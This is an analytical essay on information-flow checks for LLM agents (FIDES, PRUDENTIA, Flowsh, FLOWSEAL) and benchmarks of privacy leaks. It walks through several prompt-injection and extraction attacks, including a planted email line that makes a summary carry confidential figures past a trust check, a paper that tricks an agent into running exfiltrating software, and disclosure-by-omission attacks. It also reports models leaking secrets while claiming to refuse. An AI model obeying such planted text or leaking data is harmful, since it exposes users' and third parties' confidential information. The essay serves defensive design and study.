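Most useful systems declassify some data, deliberately releasing it beyond its reader set. A password checker, for example, reveals a little about the password each time it rejects a guess. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced a condition that limits an attacker's influence over such releases. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) summarises the original version as requiring that no attacker learn more by acting on the system than by only watching it.

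The 2001 definition applied to abstract state machines. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification* (2004), carried it over to programs and showed how to enforce it by analysing a program before it runs. The longer journal version, *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, gives a one-line example:

`if x then y := declassify(z)`

Here z is secret, y is public, and `declassify` marks an intended release. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can get a different secret copied into z controls what it releases. The release is robust only if the attacker can do neither.

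The definition compares four runs. Let O(d, a) be everything Marco can observe when the agent works on data d and he has sent it the text a. For any two texts a and a′, robustness requires that

if O(d₁, a) = O(d₂, a), then O(d₁, a′) = O(d₂, a′).

Suppose d₁ and d₂ differ only in Priya's figures. If a polite email from Marco gets the same reply in both cases, no other email he could write may get different replies. If Alex has told the agent to send Marco the figures, the replies already differ after the polite email, so the condition demands nothing more for this pair. It still protects everything else. Two versions of the data that differ only in salaries would produce the same reply to the polite email, so they must also produce the same reply to an email with a planted request for salaries. (The full definition makes an allowance for programs that never finish, because a clumsy attacker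 could hang the program and learn less than somebody who merely watched.)

Robustness helps in practice because a reviewer only has to examine what the system releases when nobody attacks it. Myers and colleagues add that robustness alone doesn't establish that a release is secure. For instance, it doesn't cover who has the right to release the data. Alex's instruction to send Marco the figures satisfies robustness even though the figures came from Priya, who left Marco out.

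If passing either check is enough, a message that fails the reader check can go out only if the decision to send it is trusted. An attacker can't influence a trusted decision, so Costa and colleagues conclude that such a release "can be assumed to be intentional". This argument for accepting either check holds only if the attacker had no influence on the release and somebody therefore intended it. Both conditions depend on how the software implements the trust check and on what the model does.

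### Which rule FIDES applies to which tool

Costa and colleagues assigned a rule to each of 27 tools when they tested FIDES, their agent design with hidden variables. For these tests they implemented a relaxed trust check, `P1*`, which uses only the trust label on the call, not the labels on the arguments.

| Rule | Number of tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Either check suffices | 5 | Send an email, a direct message or a channel message; create a calendar event; add text to a file |
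| Trust check only | 21 | Among others: delete an email, send money, change a password, book a hotel, share a file, add someone to a channel, publish a web page |
| Both checks required | 1 | Add participants to a calendar event |

For 26 of the 27 tools, a trusted decision is enough. The reader set can affect the outcome only for the five tools where it offers another way to pass, and for the calendar tool, where it is compulsory. It does not affect whether the agent may publish a web page, even though anyone can read the page.

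The calendar rules are inconsistent. Suppose Alex asks the agent to add Marco to a meeting whose description contains the sales figures. The call fails because Marco isn't authorised to read them. But the agent could create a new meeting with the same description and invite him, because creating an event requires passing only one of the two checks, and Alex's request passes the trust check.

The ban on untrusted links has a similar exception. Costa and colleagues made the ban part of the reader check, so a trusted decision overrides it in the five tools where passing either check is enough. If Alex asks the agent to forward an email it hasn't opened, the agent will forward any phishing link inside. Alex may want this, but the ban protects his colleagues only when the agent's context is already untrusted.

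### Microsoft's policy for a Teams channel, line by line

Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel uses the same combination, but it asks the user where FIDES would block. It is written in Rego, a language for access rules, and works as follows:

1. **Read the trust label.** `context_trusted` is true if the label on the call as a whole is "trusted".
2. **Find who is missing.** `missing` contains the channel members who are not in the reader set on the text of the post.
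3. **Allow a trusted call.** If `context_trusted` is true, the post goes out, whoever is in `missing`.
4. **Allow a permitted flow.** Otherwise, if `missing` is empty, the post also goes out.
5. **Ask.** Otherwise the user sees a message that sending the post would declassify it to the users in `missing`, with their account IDs.
6. **Deny.** The policy refuses anything that none of these rules covers. The rule for asking applies whenever `missing` has zero or more members, so a refusal should occur only if the policy couldn't work out `missing` at all, for example because the server didn't return a member list.

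In Microsoft's sample call, the agent wants to post that the company will announce a new model on Friday. The call is untrusted, and only two people are allowed to read the text. If they are the channel's only members, the message is posted automatically. If the channel has a third member, the user is asked first. If the call were trusted, the message would be posted to all three automatically.

When a line planted by an attacker tries to post the sales figures to a channel that includes Marco, the policy asks Alex whether to allow the post instead of blocking it. The software still prevents the attacker from releasing the figures unnoticed, but whether they stay private now depends on how carefully Alex reads the question.

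### When the model makes a mistake

In Microsoft's inbox example, the agent's reply has the reader set {Alex}, so it must not go to Marco without approval. This holds only if the reader check is compulsory. If an email tool used the same rule as the Teams policy, the reply would need approval only if the software treated at least one of the two emails as untrusted.

It might well trust both emails. Microsoft and GitHub label content from private repositories as trusted, and a company could reasonably treat internal mail the same way. The agent's context is then still trusted after the agent reads them. The agent carelessly puts the figures into the reply. The reader check fails but the trust check passes, so Marco gets the figures, even though no attacker was involved and nobody intended to release them.

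The same thing happens if Alex asks the agent to send a confidential file to Marc in the legal department and the model picks Marco. The decision is based entirely on Alex's request, so it counts as trusted. The reader check alone would have caught the mistake if Marco was not allowed to open the file.

The FIDES tests include an example of a poor decision in a trusted context. A banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted, and the model didn't open them. It judged one transaction suspicious because the amount was high, and changed the password. The benchmark counted the task as completed, and the agent broke no rule, because the model had seen only trusted data. Costa and colleagues still attribute the outcome to an incorrect decision by the model.

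Kolluri and colleagues accept this limit, writing that label checks can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not against hallucinations or misread instructions. For accidental leaks, then, it is better to make the reader check compulsory and ask the user when it fails. Alex would have to confirm some releases he had already asked for, but he would also find out when the agent was about to make one he hadn't asked for.

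### When an attacker writes the argument

The assumption that an attacker can't influence a trusted call also fails if the check ignores arguments. Suppose Alex asks the agent to send Marco a summary of today's mail. He has in mind a few lines about who wrote and what needs doing. Marco has sent an email that says any summary should quote the latest sales figures in full. With hidden variables and the implemented trust check, the run could go like this:

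1. The main model reads only Alex's request, so its context is trusted and public.
2. It calls `read_emails`. The software hides the untrusted email bodies in variables.
3. It asks the quarantined model to summarise the hidden emails. The quarantined model obeys Marco's line and includes the figures.
4. The software stores the summary in a new variable. Its trust label is untrusted and its reader set is {Alex}.
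5. The main model calls `send_message` with Marco as the recipient and the hidden summary as the text.
6. The reader check fails, because Marco is not in {Alex}. The software turns to the trust check, which looks only at the call. Alex's request led to the call, so it passes and the summary goes out.

This follows from the definitions, and Costa and colleagues do not report testing it. They suggest requiring trusted arguments where an emptied summary would be a problem. A planted line that can empty a summary can also make it include confidential information.

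The release isn't robust, because the line Marco planted in his email makes the summary depend on Priya's figures. If he had sent a harmless email, the summary might have said only that Priya had sent a sales preview, whatever her figures were. Marco controls what Alex's agent writes to him, though not whether it writes.

The stricter check in the formal part of the same paper blocks the message. It joins the trust labels on the call, the recipient and the summary. With T for trusted and U for untrusted,

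T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U,

so the trust check fails as well, and neither check lets the message through.

Myers and colleagues had found the same gap in an earlier rule for programs. In a simplified version of their example, z and v are both secret and an attacker can influence x:

`if x then y := z else y := v; w := declassify(y)`

The program always releases y, so the attacker doesn't affect the decision to release. But x determines which of the two secrets y contains. The earlier rule accepted the program because it checked only the point where the release happened. Myers and colleagues closed the gap by requiring the released data to be trusted too. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) explains that, in general, an attacker who can influence a secret input may affect how much a program reveals, even without affecting the decision to release.

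Later descriptions of the trust check for agents don't settle which arguments must be trusted. Kim and colleagues require "all relevant arguments" to be trusted, while Kolluri and colleagues require it of each argument that needs to be. A policy author therefore has to decide which arguments matter. For a message that goes beyond its authorised readers, both the recipients and the text matter. Costa and colleagues suggest elsewhere that a messaging tool could require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text. This would stop an attacker from redirecting the summary to another address, but not from choosing its contents.

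Microsoft's Teams policy checks only the trust label on the tool call as a whole, so it would have the same gap in any agent that can pass hidden text to the tool and labels that text separately.

Under the strict check, Alex could no longer have the agent forward an untrusted email to somebody outside the email's reader set, even if he knew exactly what it contained. In the FIDES tests, a field such as the body of an email counted as untrusted everywhere if any attack in the benchmark used it. With labels like these, nearly everything in an inbox would need approval before it could go to a new reader. That is awkward, but emails from outside the company are also the most likely place for a planted line.

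### Vouching for untrusted data

Endorsement means deliberately relabelling untrusted data as trusted. It lets Alex use an email he has reason to believe, and it raises the question of when he should do so.

Myers and colleagues describe a shop that sells information. A customer chooses one of two secret items, and the program releases it. The release isn't robust, because an untrusted customer controls what the program reveals. But the shop is willing to sell either item, so the program can endorse the customer's choice. To analyse such programs, Myers and colleagues treat an endorsed value as if it could be anything, and ask whether the attacker has any influence beyond that. They call the resulting property qualified robustness.

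This suggests that Alex can safely endorse a piece of data if he would accept the result whatever the data contained. If he offers Marco one of two reports and would be content for Marco to have either, he can safely endorse Marco's answer of "1" or "2". He can rarely do the same with a free-text email, because it could contain any request. FIDES's exception for untrusted yes-or-no answers rests on a similar idea.

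Myers and colleagues forbid endorsement at any point in a program that an attacker can influence, because otherwise the attacker could decide when to relabel his own data. Similarly, an agent that has read text planted by an attacker should not be able to use that text as grounds for endorsing anything.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (2017) adds another condition, transparent endorsement. A program may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it was able to read it. The paper's example is a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob. Bob can't see Alice's bid, but in a badly designed program he can have his bid set to hers plus one. If the program then endorses his bid, he wins at the lowest possible price without learning what she offered.

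An agent could run into the same trick with suppliers' quotes. Sam writes in his email that his price is one euro below the lowest other offer. A quarantined model that reads all the quotes together might calculate that figure and enter it as Sam's price. Alex would see an ordinary figure and have no reason to doubt it.

With reader sets, the condition has a simple form. Let W be everyone who could have influenced a text. Alex should endorse it only if

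W ⊆ S.

Sam's email by itself passes, because Sam wrote it and may read it. The table of prices fails, because Sam influenced it and may not read his rivals' offers. The summary that Marco manipulated fails for the same reason. So Alex should vouch for individual emails before a model combines them, not for the combination. The software can't enforce this with only a "trusted" or "untrusted" label, because the check depends on who the possible writers were.

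### Endorsement without blanket declassification

If a PRUDENTIA user endorses a hidden variable, the model can read the contents while its context stays trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten to-do items that each need a sensitive action, where one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Opening the variable without asking the user makes sense if the model only needs the contents to answer a question and won't take any sensitive action afterwards.

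PRUDENTIA has no matching option to permanently open a confidential document to new readers. Alex might let Marco see the figures for a budget meeting but not want them sent to a channel that also includes suppliers, so Kolluri and colleagues have such releases approved call by call.

However, their rule for sending partly undoes this caution. PRUDENTIA allows a message to be sent if either the trust check or the reader check passes. Suppose Alex endorses both Priya's email and Marco's because neither contains a suspicious instruction. The context stays trusted, so the agent may now send Priya's figures to Marco, or anyone else, without asking Alex again. Alex endorsed the emails only as trustworthy, but the software also stops enforcing their reader sets. Kolluri and colleagues don't report such a case, but it follows from their rules. Making the reader check compulsory would prevent this,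 because endorsement changes only the trust label, not the reader set.

### Leaving it to the user

Copilot in Teams group chats, which Microsoft lists as a public preview, comes close to having a compulsory reader check. It answers using the data of the person who asks. If everyone in the chat has access to the sources it used, or if the answer comes from the web, everyone sees the answer immediately. Otherwise, Copilot shows a preview only to the person who asked, who can approve it for the whole chat to see or reject it.

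This design keeps the question even when a trusted user made the request, whereas the Teams channel policy skips it. The user also judges the finished answer, including anything the model put in by mistake. If the user rejects the answer, though, all members see a notice that Copilot couldn't share a response. A colleague who knows how the feature works can infer that the answer drew on something not everyone in the chat is allowed to open.

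In all these designs, the agent's user decides, even when the data belongs to someone else. If Alex asks Copilot about quarterly sales in a chat with Marco, Alex can approve an answer based on Priya's preview. An agent could instead ask Priya and wait for her reply, but it would need labels that record who owns the data, like those of Myers and Liskov.

### Approval fatigue

Asking people for permission works only if they read the question. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions may have been harmless. The falling attention is more worrying. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time and has little reason to change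 the habit before a dangerous one appears.

The main reason to let a trusted decision suffice is that the user faces fewer questions. Kolluri and colleagues want the software to ask only about calls that it can't show to be safe. But a passed reader check is a better reason to skip the question than a passed trust check. When the reader check passes, nobody gains access to new data, so there is no release to approve. When only the trust check passes, someone is about to receive data that they couldn't read before. A question at that point concerns a real disclosure, and it shouldn't come up often if the agent mostly writes to people about their own correspondence.

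Approvals should also be narrow. In Flowsh, each approval of a network request covers one label and one destination, and lasts for a single command. If the agent reads something more restricted in the meantime, its label changes and the old approval no longer applies. It would be sensible to tie email approvals to the exact text and recipients as well. Otherwise the agent could get approval for one message and send another with the same label.

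### What a good prompt shows

Users can't easily judge an approval prompt that shows only the requested action. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to compare a confidential design with published papers. One of the papers contains a planted instruction to install a program called `acme-compare` and run it on the design. An ordinary prompt shows an installation command much like earlier ones, so the user approves it, and the program sends the design to the attacker. Flowsh instead reports the effects that need approval, here that confidential data may leave the computer and that the command would overwrite protected files.

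Microsoft recommends that a prompt highlight where untrusted data came from, or which data would reach new people and who they are. Its sample policy for Teams lists the new readers' account IDs but doesn't show which document they were not supposed to see. The IDs are long strings of letters and digits, so few people could tell from one that the agent was about to write to Marco.

A better prompt would show Alex that Marco isn't a reader of Priya's sales preview, that the agent had read the preview before it wrote this reply, and that Marco's own email prompted the reply. The full text and all the recipients would appear below. The software would have to store each source and its reader set to produce this prompt, because the running label {Alex} doesn't include them.

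Kolluri and colleagues note that an attacker can't stop the software from asking the user, because the labels determine when it asks, but may be able to manipulate what the user sees. A planted instruction could make the model begin the message with "Priya has already agreed to this". The software should therefore write the prompt's explanation from its labels, without the model's help, and clearly separate it from the text of the message.

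Besides saying yes or no, Alex should be able to have the agent redraft the reply to Marco without Priya's email. The new draft would have the reader set {Alex, Marco} and could go out without anybody's approval. Similarly, when a command in Flowsh would change several files and the user objects to one of the changes, the user can reject them all and ask the agent for a new command that leaves that file alone.

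## Could the model itself judge what each reader should see?

In the designs described so far, software compares lists of people, and when the lists don't match, somebody may have to answer a question. A language model can read the message and take the conversation into account. Letting it decide what each recipient should see would spare Alex most of the questions. It might also judge whether a fact is appropriate to send, whereas a reader set only lists who is allowed to read it.

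### Permission and appropriateness

The best-known account of this difference is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's privacy theory, contextual integrity. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that in a medical setting, for example, it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five parameters that describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition for passing the information on). A flow is appropriate only if all five fit the norms of the setting.

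Of these five, the reader check compares only the recipient with a list. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which an agent may need when arranging a delivery but shouldn't include in a product-support request. A company that handles both deliveries and support would be in the reader set both times.

Reader sets can therefore be too strict. Suppose Priya's email with the sales preview also mentions that the office lift will be out of order on Friday. Marco asks whether he can bring up a heavy display stand that day. The label on anything the agent writes from Priya's email excludes Marco, so the software blocks the answer, even though a human colleague would have told him about the lift.

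The checks can also be too loose. Suppose the team's holiday rota is open to the whole company and includes a comment that Dana is away for chemotherapy. Marco asks when her report will be ready, and the agent replies that it will be late because of her chemotherapy. The reply passes the check because Marco is allowed to open the rota, but giving him the date of her return would have been enough.

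Better permissions would help in both cases, but people write emails and rotas without sorting the facts by audience. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) argues that strictly separating information can be infeasible because it is entangled in practice, and proposes training models to reason about what is appropriate. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that fixed filtering rules aren't enough, because a detail that is fine to tell a close friend may be risky to tell a manager. Researchers have turned privacy norms into formal rules, but they took the norms from legislation. Few offices have written rules about who should be told about lifts and illnesses, but a language model has learned many such norms from ordinary text.

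### How well models judge

Models often misjudge what a reader should see, even when nobody is attacking them. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents in simulated companies could pass on the essential content of a task and withhold sensitive material found alongside it. Leading models had violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9%, and models that were better at the task often committed more violations.

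Group chats are harder still because N recipients and K private facts make N × K combinations of fact and recipient, and a single inappropriate combination is a leak. The reader check handles this with one set comparison, but a model has to keep track of who knows what.

In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) built 562 workplace group chats to measure the difference. In each chat, an assistant speaks for one member of a team of 20. It has notes from that person's earlier private conversations, which mix sensitive facts with practical preferences. For instance, someone with a chronic illness might want to avoid extra work. The chat ends with a legitimate question to the assistant, such as one about scheduling. A good answer uses the preference without revealing the illness. Another model judged whether each answer leaked the private fact and whether it used at least one helpful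 detail.

The researchers tested seven models. To compare group chats with one-to-one conversations, they gave each model the same material and told it either that the whole group would see the answer or that only the person asking would. Both versions included a note on who should not receive the sensitive information. The table shows four of the models, and its last three columns give results from group chats without that note.

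| Model | Leaks, one-to-one, with note | Leaks, group, with note | Leaks, group, no note | Leaks, group, strictest privacy prompt | Useful answers before and after that prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 27% | 49% | 9% | 82%, 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 23% | 39% | 9% | 75%, 66% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41% | 63% | 65% | 51% | 81%, 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 61% | 65% | 54% | 70%, 67% |

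All but one of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked more in groups. Strict privacy instructions helped the two strongest models a great deal but made their answers less useful. They helped the small models much less. Another prompt, PrivacyChecker, makes the model reason about privacy in explicit steps. It cut GPT-5.5's leaks to 13% and kept 72% of its answers useful.

Ruzzetti and colleagues counted every disclosure of a private fact as a leak, though some coworkers might not have minded. They also generated the chats with a model. The comparison between group and one-to-one conversations is more informative than the exact leak rates, because both kinds of conversation share these limits.

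They then asked the models simpler questions about 200 of the chats: who was taking part, who already knew the secret, and whether it would be appropriate to tell one person or the whole group. The Llama models mostly lost track of the participants. The strongest models either misjudged what was appropriate to tell the group or answered every question correctly but still leaked the secret. The leaks after correct answers suggest that a separate model that only inspects the message might do better than the agent that writes it.

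### Giving the model the list

A developer could put the reader set in the prompt so that the model doesn't need social judgement. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in 216 access-control scenarios in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. The agent holds a restricted resource, such as a salary database, and a list of the people authorised to see it. It is told to give them the full content and refuse everyone else. Some unauthorised users claim to be authorised, press for an urgent answer or play a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who get nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for.

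Of the 26 models, only GPT-5.2 scored 100% for privacy, but it served 61% of the authorised users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served 97.5% of them and scored 77% for privacy. GLM-5.3 had the best balance, at 98% and 93%. Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth.

GPT-5.2's perfect score also depended on other speakers being present. When Yang and colleagues reran the scenarios without them, it revealed secrets in 32% of the runs in which it was alone with the attacker. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to open a vault for an unauthorised user, then revealed a secret session ID while still stating that direct access to the vault was prohibited. Applying R ⊆ S to a list that is already in the prompt requires no social insight, so these failures are a strong argument for leaving that comparison to code. Yang and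 colleagues also call for authorisation checks outside the model.

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) did this on the same benchmark. Its software works out each user's permissions before the model runs, gives each user a separate context, and scans every reply for strings that the user may not see. It preserved privacy under all the attacks with four models, and raised the utility score by 0.28 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the benchmark's secrets are mostly things like keys and passwords, which software can search for. A search for strings wouldn't recognise a paraphrase of Priya's sales figures.

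Some newer models follow an explicit confidentiality policy much better, but others don't. *SwarmLeak* (November 2026) tested five models in professional group chats. A single attacker got protected information from GLM 5.2 in 0.6% of runs and from Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 99.4%. Muse Glimmer 30B never leaked. GLM 5.2 had retrieved protected information in 64.3% of its runs, so in most runs it avoided a leak only by leaving that information out of its messages.

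### Requests that don't look like requests

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) shows how privacy rules in a prompt can fail without any prompt injection. In its main example, Jane's agent has access to Mark's mental-health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. Under strict rules in the prompt, the agent must check who sent any request for information, ask Mark for consent and wait for a reply from his own account. But it does this only if the model recognises the message as a request for information.

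One attack presents the request as shared work. Emily invites Jane to contribute to a joint document, and the agent treats this as ordinary collaboration and writes down what it knows. Another uses disclosure by omission. Emily supplies a list of true and false entries about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing sensitive, but the entries it leaves are the true ones. This works only if Emily already has plausible guesses. The third attack splits the exchange between two channels, so that the conversation in one looks harmless while the agent discloses the information in the other.

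Against this prompt, the attacks extracted 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items respectively. Two older attacks, which relied on impersonation and pressure, extracted only 1.9% and 3.0%. A simpler version of the prompt leaked less under all three new attacks, so the extra rules had weakened the agent's resistance to new attacks while improving its resistance to familiar ones. Changing the agent's model didn't help either, as the leak rate under the shared-work attack was between 52% and 62% for all three models tested.

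In the basic agent loop, the invitation to collaborate would make no difference, because text based on Mark's record has a label that excludes Emily and so can't go onto a page she can open. Disclosure by omission is harder to stop, because the software has to treat an edit to a shared page as a message to everyone who can see the page, and the agent's choice of what to delete as part of that message. If deletions are exempt from the reader check, readers can infer the answer from what was deleted, which is an implicit flow.

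Costa and colleagues describe FIDES, the agent design with hidden variables, as having a policy engine that "deterministically enforces security policies", so confusing the language model doesn't switch off the check. Shim and colleagues wrongly claim that FIDES would be vulnerable too, on the grounds that the model performs all of its policy enforcement. They didn't include FIDES in their tests.

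### A check in code with a model inside it

Their own defence, FLOWSEAL, moves the decision to check out of the model's hands but keeps a model for part of the decision itself:

1. **Registration.** Before the agent starts, somebody registers each sensitive record with its text, its owner and the people authorised to receive it. Software can take some of this from email headers or document permissions.
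2. **Tracking.** The software treats all registered records as possibly read from the start. A summary of two records needs authorisation for both.
3. **Interception.** Code examines every call that writes or shares something. It allows calls to trusted recipients and refuses calls to blocked ones. For anybody else, it finds the records that the recipient isn't authorised to receive. If there are none, the call goes ahead.
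4. **Content check.** Otherwise, a separate model receives only those records and the proposed text. It answers SAFE if the text contains nothing derivable from the records, and BLOCKED if the text reveals, confirms, denies or paraphrases any of them.
5. **Consent.** After a refusal, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner of the record for permission.

The isolated model doesn't receive the conversation, so Emily's story about a joint project doesn't reach it directly. The last step also sends the question to Mark, whose information it is, whereas Microsoft's designs send it to the agent's user.

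Across eight attacks, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. The three new attacks extracted 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. With FLOWSEAL, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, such as giving Emily general advice on supporting Mark. With the best of the five rival defences, it completed 75.9% but leaked up to 54.7% of the sensitive items under the new attacks.

Shim and colleagues also removed or altered parts of the system to see what each contributed. The leak rates below are for the shared-work attack.

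| Version of FLOWSEAL | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No instructions telling the agent how the system works | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Content check always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Content check always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |

The last row is the study's closest test of a pure reader check, and it shows why a designer might want a model to inspect the content. But it exaggerates how much reader sets would block, because every recipient in these tests was unknown to the system, every record counted as read from the start, and the owners ignored all requests for consent. A reader check in Alex's office would let through many messages between people who already share the data.

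The second row is more worrying. Removing the instructions to the agent raised the leak rate from 0.5% to 8.8%. Shim and colleagues describe these instructions as "not security-critical", because the code intercepts the call even if the agent ignores them. Presumably, the agent tried to disclose more often without them, and the content check missed some of the attempts.

A small test of disclosure by omission used real Gmail and Notion accounts with fictional patients. It compared FLOWSEAL with a version of PrivacyChecker that has a model judge each flow by contextual integrity. The leak rate was 34.7% with PrivacyChecker and 0% with FLOWSEAL. This version of PrivacyChecker was only advisory, so the agent could ignore the model's judgment and write to the page anyway. The test counted a leak only when a fact appeared word for word.

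One test run shows how an attacker can exploit contextual integrity by writing a misleading context. Emily's page described the exchange as coordinating medical treatment. PrivacyChecker accepted that description as the transmission principle and approved the disclosure.

### What the theorem leaves to the model

Shim and colleagues prove that FLOWSEAL never sends anything derived from a protected record to an unauthorised recipient, unless the content check wrongly returns SAFE. The proof is short because the code sends every doubtful message to the content check. The check's error rate has to be measured by experiment.

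The theorem also covers only registered records. In one failed run, the agent released a health detail that nobody had registered. FLOWSEAL checks only registered records and has no strict default for anything else.

Even with a complete list, the content check can miss a paraphrase or a value buried in a longer sentence. Shim and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests a related problem with 5,000 messages in which several weak clues together reveal a private fact. Existing privacy detectors did poorly, and large commercial models did much better than small local ones. A model with only 4 billion parameters beat all of them after training on the task, so the skill can be learned, at least for messages of the same kind. Human reviewers rarely spotted the clues unaided, so people answering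 approval prompts are likely to miss them too.

Repeated attempts make errors more likely. After a refusal, a FLOWSEAL agent often rewrites its message and tries again. Suppose the content check misses 2% of leaking drafts, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 such drafts gets through is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

Real mistakes probably aren't independent, since a model that recognises a fact in one draft will often recognise it in the next. But an attacker can keep varying the request. Rewording a message doesn't change the result of the reader check as long as the label and recipients stay the same.

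The attacker may also be able to influence the content check by planting an instruction in the proposed message, which the isolated model still reads. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their threat model and rely on other defences against it. The model's decision could therefore depend on the attacker's text, which robust declassification is meant to prevent.

Refusals can reveal information. A label check would treat a right and a wrong guess about Mark's diagnosis alike if they had the same label. A content check compares each guess with the record, so it might block the right one and let a wrong one through. Its instructions are meant to prevent this by having it block denials too, but that again depends on the model following them.

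### What a hybrid gains and gives up

FLOWSEAL's model judges whether a message draws on a protected record, not whether the message is appropriate. The basic agent loop instead assumes that every message draws on any protected record the agent has read. FLOWSEAL's main benefit is therefore less label creep. After reading Priya's email, the agent could still thank Sam for his invoice, because the note doesn't draw on her figures.

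The two cases from Alex's office show the limits of this. If somebody has registered the whole of Priya's email, the content check should block the sentence about the lift, because it can be derived from the email. Registering only the sales figures would let the sentence through, but then a person has to pick out the sensitive parts of each email. If the software takes the readers of Dana's note from the permissions on the rota, the whole company is authorised, and the code sends the note without consulting the model. The code would catch the disclosure only if somebody had registered a shorter list of readers for the note.

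FLOWSEAL also reduces legitimate sharing. In a separate test where the owners agreed to every request to release a record, it delivered 32.7% of the items it should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the rival defences. This was largely because the agent asked for consent less often. Alex would face the same problem with a reader check if his agent gave up after a refusal instead of asking Priya.

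How much security a hybrid gives up depends on how it combines the two judgements. FLOWSEAL in effect sends a message if

R ⊆ S **or** the model answers SAFE.

One wrong answer can then release a protected record, so the reader check's guarantee no longer holds. A designer could instead send a message only if

R ⊆ S **and** the model finds the message appropriate.

Here the guarantee holds even if an attacker fools the model completely, because the message still has to pass the reader check. The model might also stop the remark about Dana's chemotherapy, though it would refuse some messages needlessly. But Marco wouldn't learn about the lift, because this version never sends anything the reader check would block. To let him know, the model could draft the one sentence he needs and show it to Alex for approval, much as Copilot's preview does with a finished answer. Alex would then decide whether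 to send a message about the broken lift that included none of Priya's sales figures.

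## How well do these checks work in tests, and where are they in use?

Four studies provide the main tests of agents that combine the reader check with the trust check. Boris Köpf, Aashish Kolluri, Shruti Tople and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin co-wrote all four while at Microsoft. They and their co-authors also chose the policies and most of the labels, so agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

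### Attacks in a simulated office

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo. The benchmark has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attackers' tasks, such as inviting somebody to the Slack workspace. To measure security, they paired every user task with every attacker's task in the same setting and planted the attacker's instructions in data the agent would read. The planted text was worded as if the attacker knew which tools the agent had.

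The tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers tested FIDES alongside a basic agent that puts everything it reads into its context, an agent that hides untrusted data in variables it can never open, and Tool Filter, a defence that has the model start by discarding any tools it won't need. They then reviewed the successful attacks and removed those that AgentDojo had misjudged or that the researchers' own policies allowed.

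| Agent | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Tool Filter | 20 | Not tested |
| Hidden variables only | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

With the checks off, FIDES did no better than Tool Filter, because the model could open a hidden variable and obey the instructions in it. The agent that could never open variables was safe without the checks but completed far fewer tasks.

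The zeros in the last column mean that the software enforced its policies every time, not that the policies rule out every harmful message.

### What enforcement costs

The next table shows the percentage of user tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. With the checks on, the software blocked any call that broke a policy, and no user could approve exceptions. The last two columns are for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI also released in 2024.

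| Setting | Basic, checks off | Basic, checks on | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on | Basic with o1, checks on | FIDES with o1, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

The basic agent performed no worse in the travel tasks, where its rise from 70% to 73% is within the variation between runs. A travel agent reads hotel reviews, which anybody could have written, so its context becomes untrusted and the trust check fails. But the reviews are public, so the reader set is still U. The agent may email a recommendation to anyone or put it in a calendar event, because the rule for these tools requires only one of the two checks to pass. Costa and colleagues note that confidentiality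 is never violated in these tasks.

In Slack, even the channel names counted as untrusted, so listing the channels tainted the agent's context. The agent then could not invite anyone, add a member to a channel or publish a web page, because these tools require a trusted decision and passing the reader check is no substitute. This probably explains much of the fall from 93.3% to 20%.

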